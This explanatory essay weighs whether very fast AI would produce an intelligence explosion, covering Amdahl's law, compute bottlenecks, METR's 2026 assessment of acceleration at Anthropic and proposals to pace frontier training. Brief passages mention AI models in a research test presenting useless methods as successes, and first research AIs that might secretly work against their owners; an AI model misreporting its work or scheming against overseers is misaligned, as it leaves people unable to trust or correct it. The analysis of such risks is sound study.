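Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, based a general objection on such delays in his 2008 essay "Thinkism". He used the term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he attributed to people who expect a superintelligence to cure ageing soon after it appears. Kelly argued that nobody can cure cancer or extend life just by thinking, because the necessary facts are not yet known. Finding them takes experiments on living things, which run for days, months or years. Similarly, he argued that even physicists 1,000 times as smart as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He accepted that computers speed up science and that simulations help, but argued that they do not make a cell's metabolism any faster.

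Kelly is right about questions whose answers are not in the existing data, but he underestimates how much people can still learn from the data they already have. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years, and it has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Working out one structure in a laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold supports both points, because it needed no new experiments to make these predictions but could not have made them without the earlier laboratory work.

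Einstein could test his general theory of relativity immediately against an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. But astronomers had to wait for a total eclipse in May 1919 to find out whether the Sun bends starlight as the theory predicts. A faster mind might have finished the theory sooner, but the eclipse would have come no earlier. Mathematics, cryptography and much of software don't depend on physical experiments or observations, so Kelly's objection hardly applies to them.

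Loosemore and Goertzel answer a similar objection from Sandberg's list of possible bottlenecks. Research laboratories today are short of good scientists. If experiments were also running as fast as physics allows, science would have reached two unrelated limits at the same time, which they find implausible. They think it far more likely that if the number of scientists doubled, some would discover quicker ways to experiment. Some experiments may also be slower than they need to be. For example, a clever experimenter studying how to make chips might learn as much from several tiny, fast experiments as from waiting for a silicon crystal to grow.

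Better technology can make some laboratory work much faster. The Human Genome Project took thirteen years to sequence a human genome, and a machine can now do it in about a day. But a biologist who wants to know whether a treatment makes mice live longer still has to wait two or three years for the mice to grow old.

The argument about coincidence is good evidence that experiments can get faster. It doesn't show that they can get 1,000 times faster, and Amdahl's law makes that the important number. Suppose a project is half thinking and half experiment, and the thinking becomes 1,000 times as fast:

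| Speed of experiments | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 times as fast |
| 10 times as fast | 20 times as fast |
| 100 times as fast | 182 times as fast |
| 1,000 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast |

Today's shortage of scientists is also weak evidence of what will be scarce later. A sensible laboratory hires scientists until another salary would achieve no more than the same money spent on equipment, so being short of both at once would be no coincidence. If thinking became 1,000 times cheaper, slow experiments would limit the laboratory more than a shortage of staff. Loosemore and Goertzel allow for this possibility, since their forecast of a thousand years of science in one year assumes that experiments don't significantly slow research.

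#### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between the two in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Instead of asking whether intelligence can solve a problem, he asks how much a little more of it would help when everything else stays the same. He lists five things that can hold it back:

- Cells, animals, people and machines work at their own pace, and some experiments have to follow one another.
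- The data may not exist. Particle physicists have many clever theories but too few measurements to choose among them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, ethical rules and people's habits and fears restrict what anyone can do.
- The laws of physics set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time, because intelligence can be used to get around them. Researchers might learn to do experiments in a dish that now require live animals, build better instruments to collect missing data, or help reform clinical trials. Only the laws of physics are completely fixed. He predicts that powerful AI could bring fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology within five to ten years, roughly a tenfold acceleration. He has in mind an AI running as millions of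 copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed.

If machines think 100 times as fast as people, Amdahl's law allows a project to speed up tenfold only when at most 9% of its original time stays as slow as before. In the drug calculation, 70% of the time stays that slow. Amodei's forecast of a tenfold acceleration therefore depends on machines removing most of the waiting, by running better experiments and many more of them in parallel.

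He gives two reasons to think they could. One is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive much of the progress in biology, and scientists could have made many of them earlier. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that researchers first noticed about 25 years before they turned it into a gene-editing tool. That delay is reasonable evidence that biology was short of insight, but some of the experiments done in those years had to come in order. In 2007, for instance, food scientists showed that the system protects yogurt bacteria against viruses, and biochemists then had to work out which molecules do the cutting. Faster thinking would have shortened the pauses between these experiments more than the experiments themselves.

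The other reason concerns trials. Amodei thinks they are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly better than nothing, so it takes a long time to tell. Statistics supports him. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, where *d* is in units of the natural variation between patients, a trial needs about

16 / *d*² patients in each group

A trial of a drug with an effect size of 0.25 needs 256 patients in each group, while a trial of one with an effect size of 0.5 needs only 64. More effective drugs would therefore make recruitment quicker, but they would not shorten the time a slow disease takes to develop or the five years a side effect might take to appear.

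### When experiments need computing power

AI research should suit a fast mind better than biology does. Its experiments are programs, so there are no patients to recruit and no cells to grow. But testing an idea for a better algorithm means training a model with it, which takes chips, and thinking faster doesn't produce more chips. AI research also has the best measurements of how far thinking can replace experiments, though even these are poor.

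A simple formula treats progress as a product of research labour *L* and computing power for experiments *C*, both set at 1 today:

speed of progress = *L*^0.6 × *C*^0.4

The exponents are rough guesses. An exponent of 0.4 for computing power means that researchers with a tenth as many chips would make progress about 40% as fast. If the number of chips stays the same, ten times the labour makes progress about four times as fast, and 1,000 times the labour makes it about 63 times as fast. This formula, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, has diminishing returns but no ceiling, so 100,000 times the labour would make progress 1,000 times as fast on the same chips.

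A more general formula allows a ceiling:

speed of progress = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well labour and chips can replace each other. When ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the first term. With *C* fixed at 1, progress can therefore never be more than 2^(−1/ρ) times as fast as today.

| Formula | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
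|---|---|---|---|
| *L*^0.6 × *C*^0.4 | 4.0 times | 63 times | No ceiling |
| ρ = −0.15 | 2.9 times | 13 times | 102 times |
| ρ = −0.2 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| ρ = −0.4 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| ρ = −1 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

With ρ at −1, the formula is Amdahl's law for a project in which half the work speeds up. The predictions range only from 1.8 to 4.0 for ten times the labour, but for 1,000 times the labour the highest is more than thirty times the lowest. Several of these formulas can therefore fit evidence from modest increases in labour, which would leave the effect of a very fast mind almost completely uncertain.

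#### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour and chips replace each other in AI research. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond to such a change by using far more chips per researcher, the two are good substitutes. The measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − ρ) in the formula with the ceiling. A value above 1 means there is no ceiling, and a value below 1 means there is one.

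Their first model gives 2.58, so labour could substitute for chips without limit. Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the biggest models of the day. Such experiments have become more expensive because the biggest models have grown faster than chip prices have fallen. This model gives −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra large experiments.

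Neither number deserves much confidence. The data set has only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on how much computing power went into experiments. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, so their second estimate could be badly wrong. The study does establish that the answer depends on whether small experiments are good enough.

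#### The case for a high ceiling

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that such bottlenecks are often overstated. It responds to Epoch AI, which had borrowed an estimate from US manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4, where ρ measures how easily one input can replace another. At that value, no amount of thinking could make AI software progress even six times as fast. Other estimates from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15.

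Davidson doubts that any of these estimates apply. Economists usually measure what happens when the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, and nobody has tested the formula over the enormous increases that AI might bring. The estimates cover the effect of adding workers, but not of having workers who think faster or better. They also tend to describe the short run, before a business has reorganised itself to use the extra labour, and fast AIs might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. Finally, the scarce input is experiments rather than chips, and doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments with models of the same ability.

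A sceptic could reply that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, and that better algorithms don't let them run more of these. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen considerably over the past ten years, because the largest models have grown faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't.

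That is a strong answer to Whitfill and Wu's second model, but weaker evidence that progress would continue on a fixed number of chips. The total computing power for smaller experiments grew enormously during those ten years, and that growth may have kept progress going. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power a weight of about two thirds in past progress. On that assumption, the returns to extra thinking alone are about a third of what they would otherwise be, which is too low for progress to keep accelerating. The paper proposes giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their results, which would be much better evidence than 27 observations.

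Davidson also relies on his own judgement of the ceiling. He thinks trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress at least tenfold, since they could run smaller experiments, stop hopeless ones early and improve every part of the process. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0 and expects scarce chips to be little hindrance until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But he gives only a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could increase effective training computation 100,000-fold within a year. Effective computation includes gains from better algorithms, so halving the operations needed for a result counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

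Besides chips for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four other possible constraints: human labour for the parts of research that AI cannot do, chips to run the AI researchers, chips to train the next model, and data. A shortage of any of these could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research.

### Thirty researchers at thirty times human speed

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what would happen if AI took over all of this research while the number of chips stayed fixed. The simulation starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with thirty equally capable AIs, each thinking thirty times as fast as a person, which gives the company 900 times its former research labour.

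The simplest calculation in the paper estimates how much that labour speeds up progress. It gives labour an exponent of 0.5, and gives the number of copies a further exponent of 0.6 to allow for duplicated effort. Thirty times as many researchers therefore make progress 30^0.3, or about 2.8, times as fast. Making each researcher thirty times as fast multiplies the rate of progress by another 30^0.5, or about 5.5, which is about twice the factor from the extra copies. Together, the two changes provide 900 times the labour but make progress only about 15 times as fast.

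Surveys gave similar answers. Five researchers' estimates translate to a software speed-up of about ten times when they considered the total directly, and 28 times when they considered each source of improvement separately. In interviews for AI 2027, researchers guessed that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by 40%, which, with some further assumptions, implies a speed-up of about 21 times. Forethought used a lower range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easier improvements. The formula with the ceiling gives a speed-up of ten times from 900 times the labour if ρ is −0.2, and about five times if ρ is −0.4.

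After the initial jump, better software adds research labour, which improves the software further. Whether this accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Forethought's median is 1.2, and with its other median values, each doubling is only about 3% quicker than the last. In the pure speed explosion, each doubling takes half as long as the last. In the simulation, *r* also falls as software approaches the limit of what any algorithm can do, so progress eventually slows.

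The simulation gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, when software and additional chips each contributed about half. So without additional chips, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress.

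Forethought describes the results as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The most important assumption is that labour and chips combine as in the Cobb-Douglas formula, where adding labour can raise output without limit even if the number of chips is fixed. The simulation also assumes that nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe, but it leaves out any growth in the number of chips, which would speed up progress.

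Even a very large software improvement might not produce very fast AIs. Forethought cites an estimate that a million-fold increase in effective computation, or about six years of progress, could mean 1,000 times as many AIs, which would be considerably more capable but think only four times as fast. If they started at thirty times human speed, they would reach 120 times.

### What happened at Anthropic

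METR staff examined Anthropic's records between August and October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees at the company, which uses AI heavily in its own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that not everyone on the team agreed, and that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

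The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR plotted the scores of released and unreleased models against the dates when they became available to most of Anthropic's staff. After October 2025 the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the change.

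METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current increase to AI, though other factors probably mattered more at first. One employee named hiring as the biggest of these. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now they try far more ideas.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could say where a removal mattered but not what had been removed, and it warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottlenecks that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D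 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of them, which is especially unfortunate for readers interested in bottlenecks.

#### Twelve times the work, twice the progress

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because people voted with emoji and may misjudge their own productivity. If the estimate is even roughly right, most of the individual researchers' speedup does not carry over into faster development of finished models.

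Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why that might happen. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) A model's capabilities depend on both training computation and algorithms, and AI speeds up progress only in algorithms. For overall progress to double in speed, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times. Because improvements also become harder to find, Cotra guesses that the required increase is now about tenfold. She compares this to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside.

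Cotra regards the rough match with the staff polls as encouraging. But she got her figure by assuming a formula and working backwards, so it can't confirm the formula. Even if the staff do work twelve times as fast, the formula with the ceiling predicts that algorithms improve 3.0 times as fast when ρ is −0.2 and 2.6 times as fast when it is −0.4. Both fit her range of two to three, although the highest possible speed of progress is 32 times today's in the first case and less than six times today's in the second.

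Anthropic's programming figures can also be interpreted in different ways. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa considers what this means for research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI does nothing for the other half, the Cobb-Douglas formula implies that eight times the code brings √8, or 2.8, times the research. If each project instead needed a fixed amount of thinking and testing per line of code, researchers could not have produced even twice as much useful code, because they would not have had time for the thinking and testing. So either they have found ways to use more code per idea or much of the new code is worth little. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output if the new code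 is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

In computer security, flaws can be found faster than they can be repaired. When Claude Mythos Preview found the weakness in HAWK, the designers could withdraw the scheme the next day because nobody was using it yet. A flaw in software that people already use has to be repaired, which can take longer.

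Finding software flaws faster doesn't shorten the work of repairing them. Maintainers have to confirm that each flaw is real, change the code, make sure that the change doesn't break other programs, and release a new version. Many of them are volunteers with other jobs.

Suppose the maintainers of a group of programs can fix twenty flaws a week, and researchers used to report twenty a week. If AI finds flaws ten times as fast, the backlog grows by 180 a week, or more than 9,000 a year. The maintainers can still fix only twenty a week, although they can now choose the twenty most dangerous. Faster discovery could even leave the programs' users less safe, since an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaws before the maintainers fix them.

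AI can help with the slow steps too. It can write the patch along with the report, and run thousands of tests on it before a maintainer sees it. If that cut the maintainer's work on each flaw from two hours to twelve minutes, the same volunteers could handle 200 a week and the backlog would stop growing. But they would have to trust the tests enough to spend only twelve minutes on a change to software that millions of people use. Hospitals, banks and factories would still have to install the new version, which some can do only when their machines can be switched off.

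## Whether the interval after human-level AI is the decisive period

Like a backlog of unrepaired flaws, the interval could be dangerous because fast machines may change things before anyone else can respond. It would be decisive if some of those changes were hard to undo and shaped whatever came later. There are four main reasons to expect this, none of them conclusive.

### What a small lead is worth

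A machine at 100 times human speed does more than eight years of thinking in a month. A laboratory that reaches that speed a month before its closest rival can spend those eight years improving its designs or finding the rival's weaknesses. Leads of this size are normal. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November 2026 that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

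The trouble with this argument is that the rival is getting faster too. How far behind it is depends on how speed grows. With the earlier model of chip design, in which AIs design their own hardware and each doubling takes eighteen months at human speed, a rival one month behind would be in this position when the leader reached 1,000 times human speed:

| Share of each design cycle that keeps to the calendar | Leader's speed | Rival's speed |
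|---|---|---|
| All (steady doubling) | 1,000 | 962 |
| Half | 1,000 | 926 |
| A tenth | 1,000 | 685 |
| None (speed explosion) | 1,000 | 35 |

A month's lead is overwhelming in a pure speed explosion but hardly matters under steady doubling. In the steady case, when the leader reaches 100 times human speed, it has done about 214 subjective years of thinking and its rival about 206, so the leader's eight extra years amount to only 4% more thinking.

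The lead could still be decisive if the leader used its month to do something irreversible, such as disabling the rival's computers. But the arithmetic doesn't show that eight years of thought would be enough for that. The lead could also vanish overnight. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, warn that China could probably steal the recipe for training an advanced AI researcher, and perhaps the model's weights as well. (They work at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027.)

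### Institutions that decide at human speed

Sandberg uses the term "cybernetic gap" for a difference in speed between a computing process and whatever is supposed to control it. The gap can grow for a long time without doing any harm and then suddenly matter a great deal. Control theory explains why. Suppose a disturbance *x* grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in a time *T*. A regulator pushes back with strength *k*, but responds to the disturbance as it was a time *τ* ago:

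d*x*/d*t* = *x*/*T* − *k* · *x*(*t* − *τ*)

Some value of *k* will bring the disturbance under control if the delay *τ* is shorter than *T*, but none will if it is longer, because a weak response lets the disturbance grow and a strong one overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. A regulator that needs three months to respond can therefore handle a problem that takes a year to grow by this factor. If faster machines make the problem grow ten times as fast, that growth takes about five weeks, and the regulator loses control even though it responds as quickly as before.

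Stock exchanges already have a cybernetic gap. Computers trade shares in less than ten milliseconds, so exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when the market moves in a specified way. Circuit breakers govern at machine speed, but only for events that somebody described in advance. Sandberg points out that a rule based on trading volume and value can miss a change in how prices move together, which may be the real warning of a crash. Speed also discourages traders from checking the news. In 2013 the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of forty years before, and oil prices jumped. A trader who stopped to verify the news would have been too late, and once prices were moving, acting on the truth alone was no longer profitable.

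Missile warnings leave people even less time to respond. A missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just enough for a telephone call between leaders. Between Islamabad and Delhi it takes five minutes, so neither government would have much time to find out whether a launch was accidental.

These examples show that people can lose control when events move faster than they can respond. It is less clear that AI research would move too fast for governments in the same way, because its important steps take weeks or months rather than milliseconds. Governments can also slow down fast processes or speed up their own decisions. Sandberg mentions proposals to slow stock markets by imposing delays. Fast advisers could help governments decide sooner. In five minutes, an adviser running at 1,000 times human speed would have three and a half subjective days to consider a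 missile alarm, although it would have no more radar data than anyone else. But governments would have to trust the advice, and Sandberg worries that automated government would be hard to understand and have little legitimacy.

Governments also do not become faster just because they could. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree.

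### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the research effort AIs can supply is growing more than 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Once AI effort matches human effort, total effort will grow at roughly the AI rate.

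One thought experiment compresses the past hundred years of discoveries into ten, with people making decisions no faster than they did. The Cuban missile crisis, which took thirteen days in 1962, would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American discussions, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect problems to arrive in quick succession, such as new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that no longer need human soldiers or officials, and the question of what people owe to digital minds. They accept that later AIs could help with many of these. But people would face some decisions before those AIs existed, and other decisions would be hard to reverse.

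The argument depends on extra thinking turning into working technology. Ten years would bring only fourteen years of progress if all technology were like the earlier drug project, but a hundred if it all matched Amodei's estimate for biology. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, thinks this is the real disagreement now. She suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI expect human-level systems soon but think they will take a very long time to transform the world. She suggests it would be clearer to ask how many years of progress, at the old rate, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI automated all their intellectual work.

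If faster thinking sped up invention only a little, the argument that this interval is decisive would be weaker but not quite defeated, because the order of inventions matters as well as their pace. For example, if a weapon takes mostly thought to develop and the defence against it takes ten years of trials, faster thinking would bring the weapon forward much more than the defence.

### Using the machines to make AI safe

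The fourth reason is more hopeful. If human-level AIs exist for some time before much stronger ones, their owners can use them to look for ways to control the stronger systems, repair software before attackers find the flaws, and prepare defences against new weapons. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that other people misuse or build carelessly. On this view, the outcome would depend in good part on how much of the AIs' time their owners give to safety. A laboratory that used half of its AI labour for safety in the interval might do more than all the human safety researchers before it.

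But the same machines speed up the work that makes AI more powerful. If safety research and capabilities research both become thirty times as fast, safety researchers have no more time relative to the problem. They gain only if safety gets a larger share of the labour, or if it depends more on thinking and less on waiting than capabilities research does. Sandberg gives a reason to doubt the latter. Some problems can be solved by forethought, but others require learning from experience, and slowing everything down helps with those. If researchers can learn how AIs misbehave only by watching them work for months, more thinking won't shorten that time.

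People also have to check the machines' work. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in Mythos's attack on weakened AES, and the models in Epoch AI's research test presented useless methods as successes. Such mistakes are especially bad in safety research, because a faulty method for detecting deception may look just like a good one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe, even with AIs speeding up the research, and calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous". That is a judgement, and nobody has yet shown how much of the work AIs could do reliably.

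### No single date for human level

In all four arguments, the interval begins when the first human-level AI arrives, but there may be no such moment. Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture but failed completely to invent a better training method. With abilities this uneven, machines will be far better than people at some tasks while still inadequate at others.

One reply is to use a practical test. Lifland and colleagues define a "superhuman AI researcher" as the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs, even if it could have the world's best human researchers instead. AIs can meet this test without being good at everything. The test sets a higher bar than the level of an ordinary capable professional, but it gives forecasters a milestone they can date.

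Uneven AI abilities may also make the start of the interval more abrupt. Suppose AIs do 90% of a research project at 100 times human speed, and people still do the other 10%. By Amdahl's law, the project is only 9.2 times as fast. Once AIs can do the last 10% equally fast, the whole project is 100 times as fast. Most of the gain would come from this final ability, even though it might look like a minor addition on a list of benchmarks.

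### Machines were fast before they were able

In Bostrom's thought experiment, a machine first thinks as well as a person and then becomes faster. Language models have developed in the opposite order, writing many times faster than people long before they could do a professional's work. In OpenAI's 2025 comparison, the best models were already about 100 times as fast as the experts, but their work was usually worse.

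If this continues, AI will already be very fast at each kind of task when it first becomes good enough to do it, so institutions will not have a period to adjust while human-level AI runs at only two or three times human speed. It is unclear how long machines will stay at roughly human ability before they become much better, and faster hardware may have little effect on that.

The objection weakens the original story more than it weakens the conclusion. Over eighteen months, a machine that starts at human speed and smoothly reaches twice that speed by the end does about 2.2 subjective years of thinking. One that runs at thirty times human speed throughout does 45 years, about twenty times as much. So with the order reversed, more can happen in a short interval. The interval is also more likely to be short, since the fast machines can start work on better ones immediately.

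The exception is any ability that first appears in a model that has to reason at enormous length to match a person. In that case, speed would still come later than the ability itself.

### Gradual gains and close rivals

Perhaps the gains will come in small steps, with several companies making them at about the same time, and nothing dramatic will happen. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, which is a strong acceleration but not an explosion. If the companies stay a few months apart, none of them will get far enough ahead to dictate terms.

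This is a good answer to the argument about leads but a weak one to the argument about institutions, because a regulator can fall behind five equal companies as easily as one. Close competition can even make the period more dangerous. Sandberg describes a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) in which teams race to build the first transformative AI and safety work slows them down. The teams tend to build unsafe AI, and the risk is greater when they know how far the others have got.

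Amodei believes competition can also improve safety, since companies copy good practices that attract staff and customers. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and that its success pushes others to go faster in both races. He also notes that Amodei himself admits a company doesn't have to be in first place to set a good example, which is a fair point against using the race to the top as a reason to stay in front.

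### Before the interval and after it

The most important choices may come before the interval begins. By then, companies will have trained the first human-level AIs, well or badly, and either protected the weights or left them easy to steal. If the first AIs to do research secretly work against their owners, eight subjective years of their labour will not help.

The length of the interval may also depend on earlier choices, if Sandberg is right that hardware overhang makes a late arrival of human-level AI more abrupt than an early one. In *Why early singularities are softer*, he warns that an abrupt arrival would find most societies unprepared. There would be little time to make the AIs "docile", and being first would be worth so much that developers would be tempted to neglect safety. An early arrival would give people years to respond, so the interval wouldn't have to be too short to use.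 This argument is less reassuring now than in 2010, because training a large model already creates an overhang.

Sandberg's reasoning also poses a problem for anyone who wants to slow AI down. If researchers pause while chip factories keep running, an early, soft arrival of human-level AI becomes a late, sharp one. He considered slowing hardware growth too, but doubted that anyone would want to. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept that almost every way of slowing AI leads to some faster progress later. They reply that this is harmful overall only if the faster progress does more harm than the extra time does good, and that it may never come all at once if the pause ends gradually.

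Vinge thought that the arrival of better minds could matter more than anything merely fast ones do. A much better mind might undo most of what happened in the interval. But fast human-level AIs will probably do much of the work of building the better minds, and their mistakes could then last. That alone doesn't make the interval decisive, because every period shapes the next, just as people will have built the fast AIs and an earlier generation taught those people. The interval is decisive only if it contains choices that nobody could have made earlier and nobody can reverse later. The best candidate is the choice of which values AIs build into their successors.

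### Six weeks and fourteen days

In September 2026, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on their risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects.

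Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future AIs more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. He still opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Some critics consider this far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new essay, he raised the lower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the dangerous level. Even if all research stopped during every wait, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days.

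OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different limit, based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor what their models do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as programming. Larsen and colleagues think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, the limit would come too late to prevent such systems.

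### How six weeks becomes two or three days

Lifland reports that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress in which effective computation determines how much AIs can help with research. Their help brings better algorithms sooner.

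In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have to estimate how much effective computation an AI needs before it can replace a company's programmers. They prefer to base this estimate on how much AIs speed up programmers now. They subtract one from the speed-up factor, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend the trend. Many other settings in their forecasting model are also uncertain, so its medians summarise a wide range of possible futures.

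Lifland assumes that Anthropic's delay postpones pretraining by six weeks while research continues. The run that starts in January can then use every improvement that researchers find in the meantime, and should produce a better model than the November run would have. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this store of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang". Anthropic mainly loses the new model's help with research during those six weeks. If the new model would make research 6% faster than the old one does (an invented figure), six weeks without it would delay research by 2.4 days.

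Repeated waits have a larger effect, because research has to do without the newest model again and again:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's medians, and he calls the assumptions behind the longer wait generous because it would have to start in January 2027 and cover even small improvements. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

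The main limitation of the two-to-three-day figure is that it covers only the training delay. Taking 100 skilled people off capabilities work should slow research by itself. The figure also comes from people who want a much longer slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. But Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction and says the model's estimate is a little low, so there is no sign that he chose the number to make Anthropic look bad.

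It also doesn't measure what Anthropic said it wanted. The company gets six full weeks to improve its security before it has a more powerful model to protect, whether or not dangerous capabilities come later as a result. If the next model is the one thieves would most want, those weeks could matter a lot.

### How soon the interval might come

Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down a great deal. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happened that quickly, they would be months apart.

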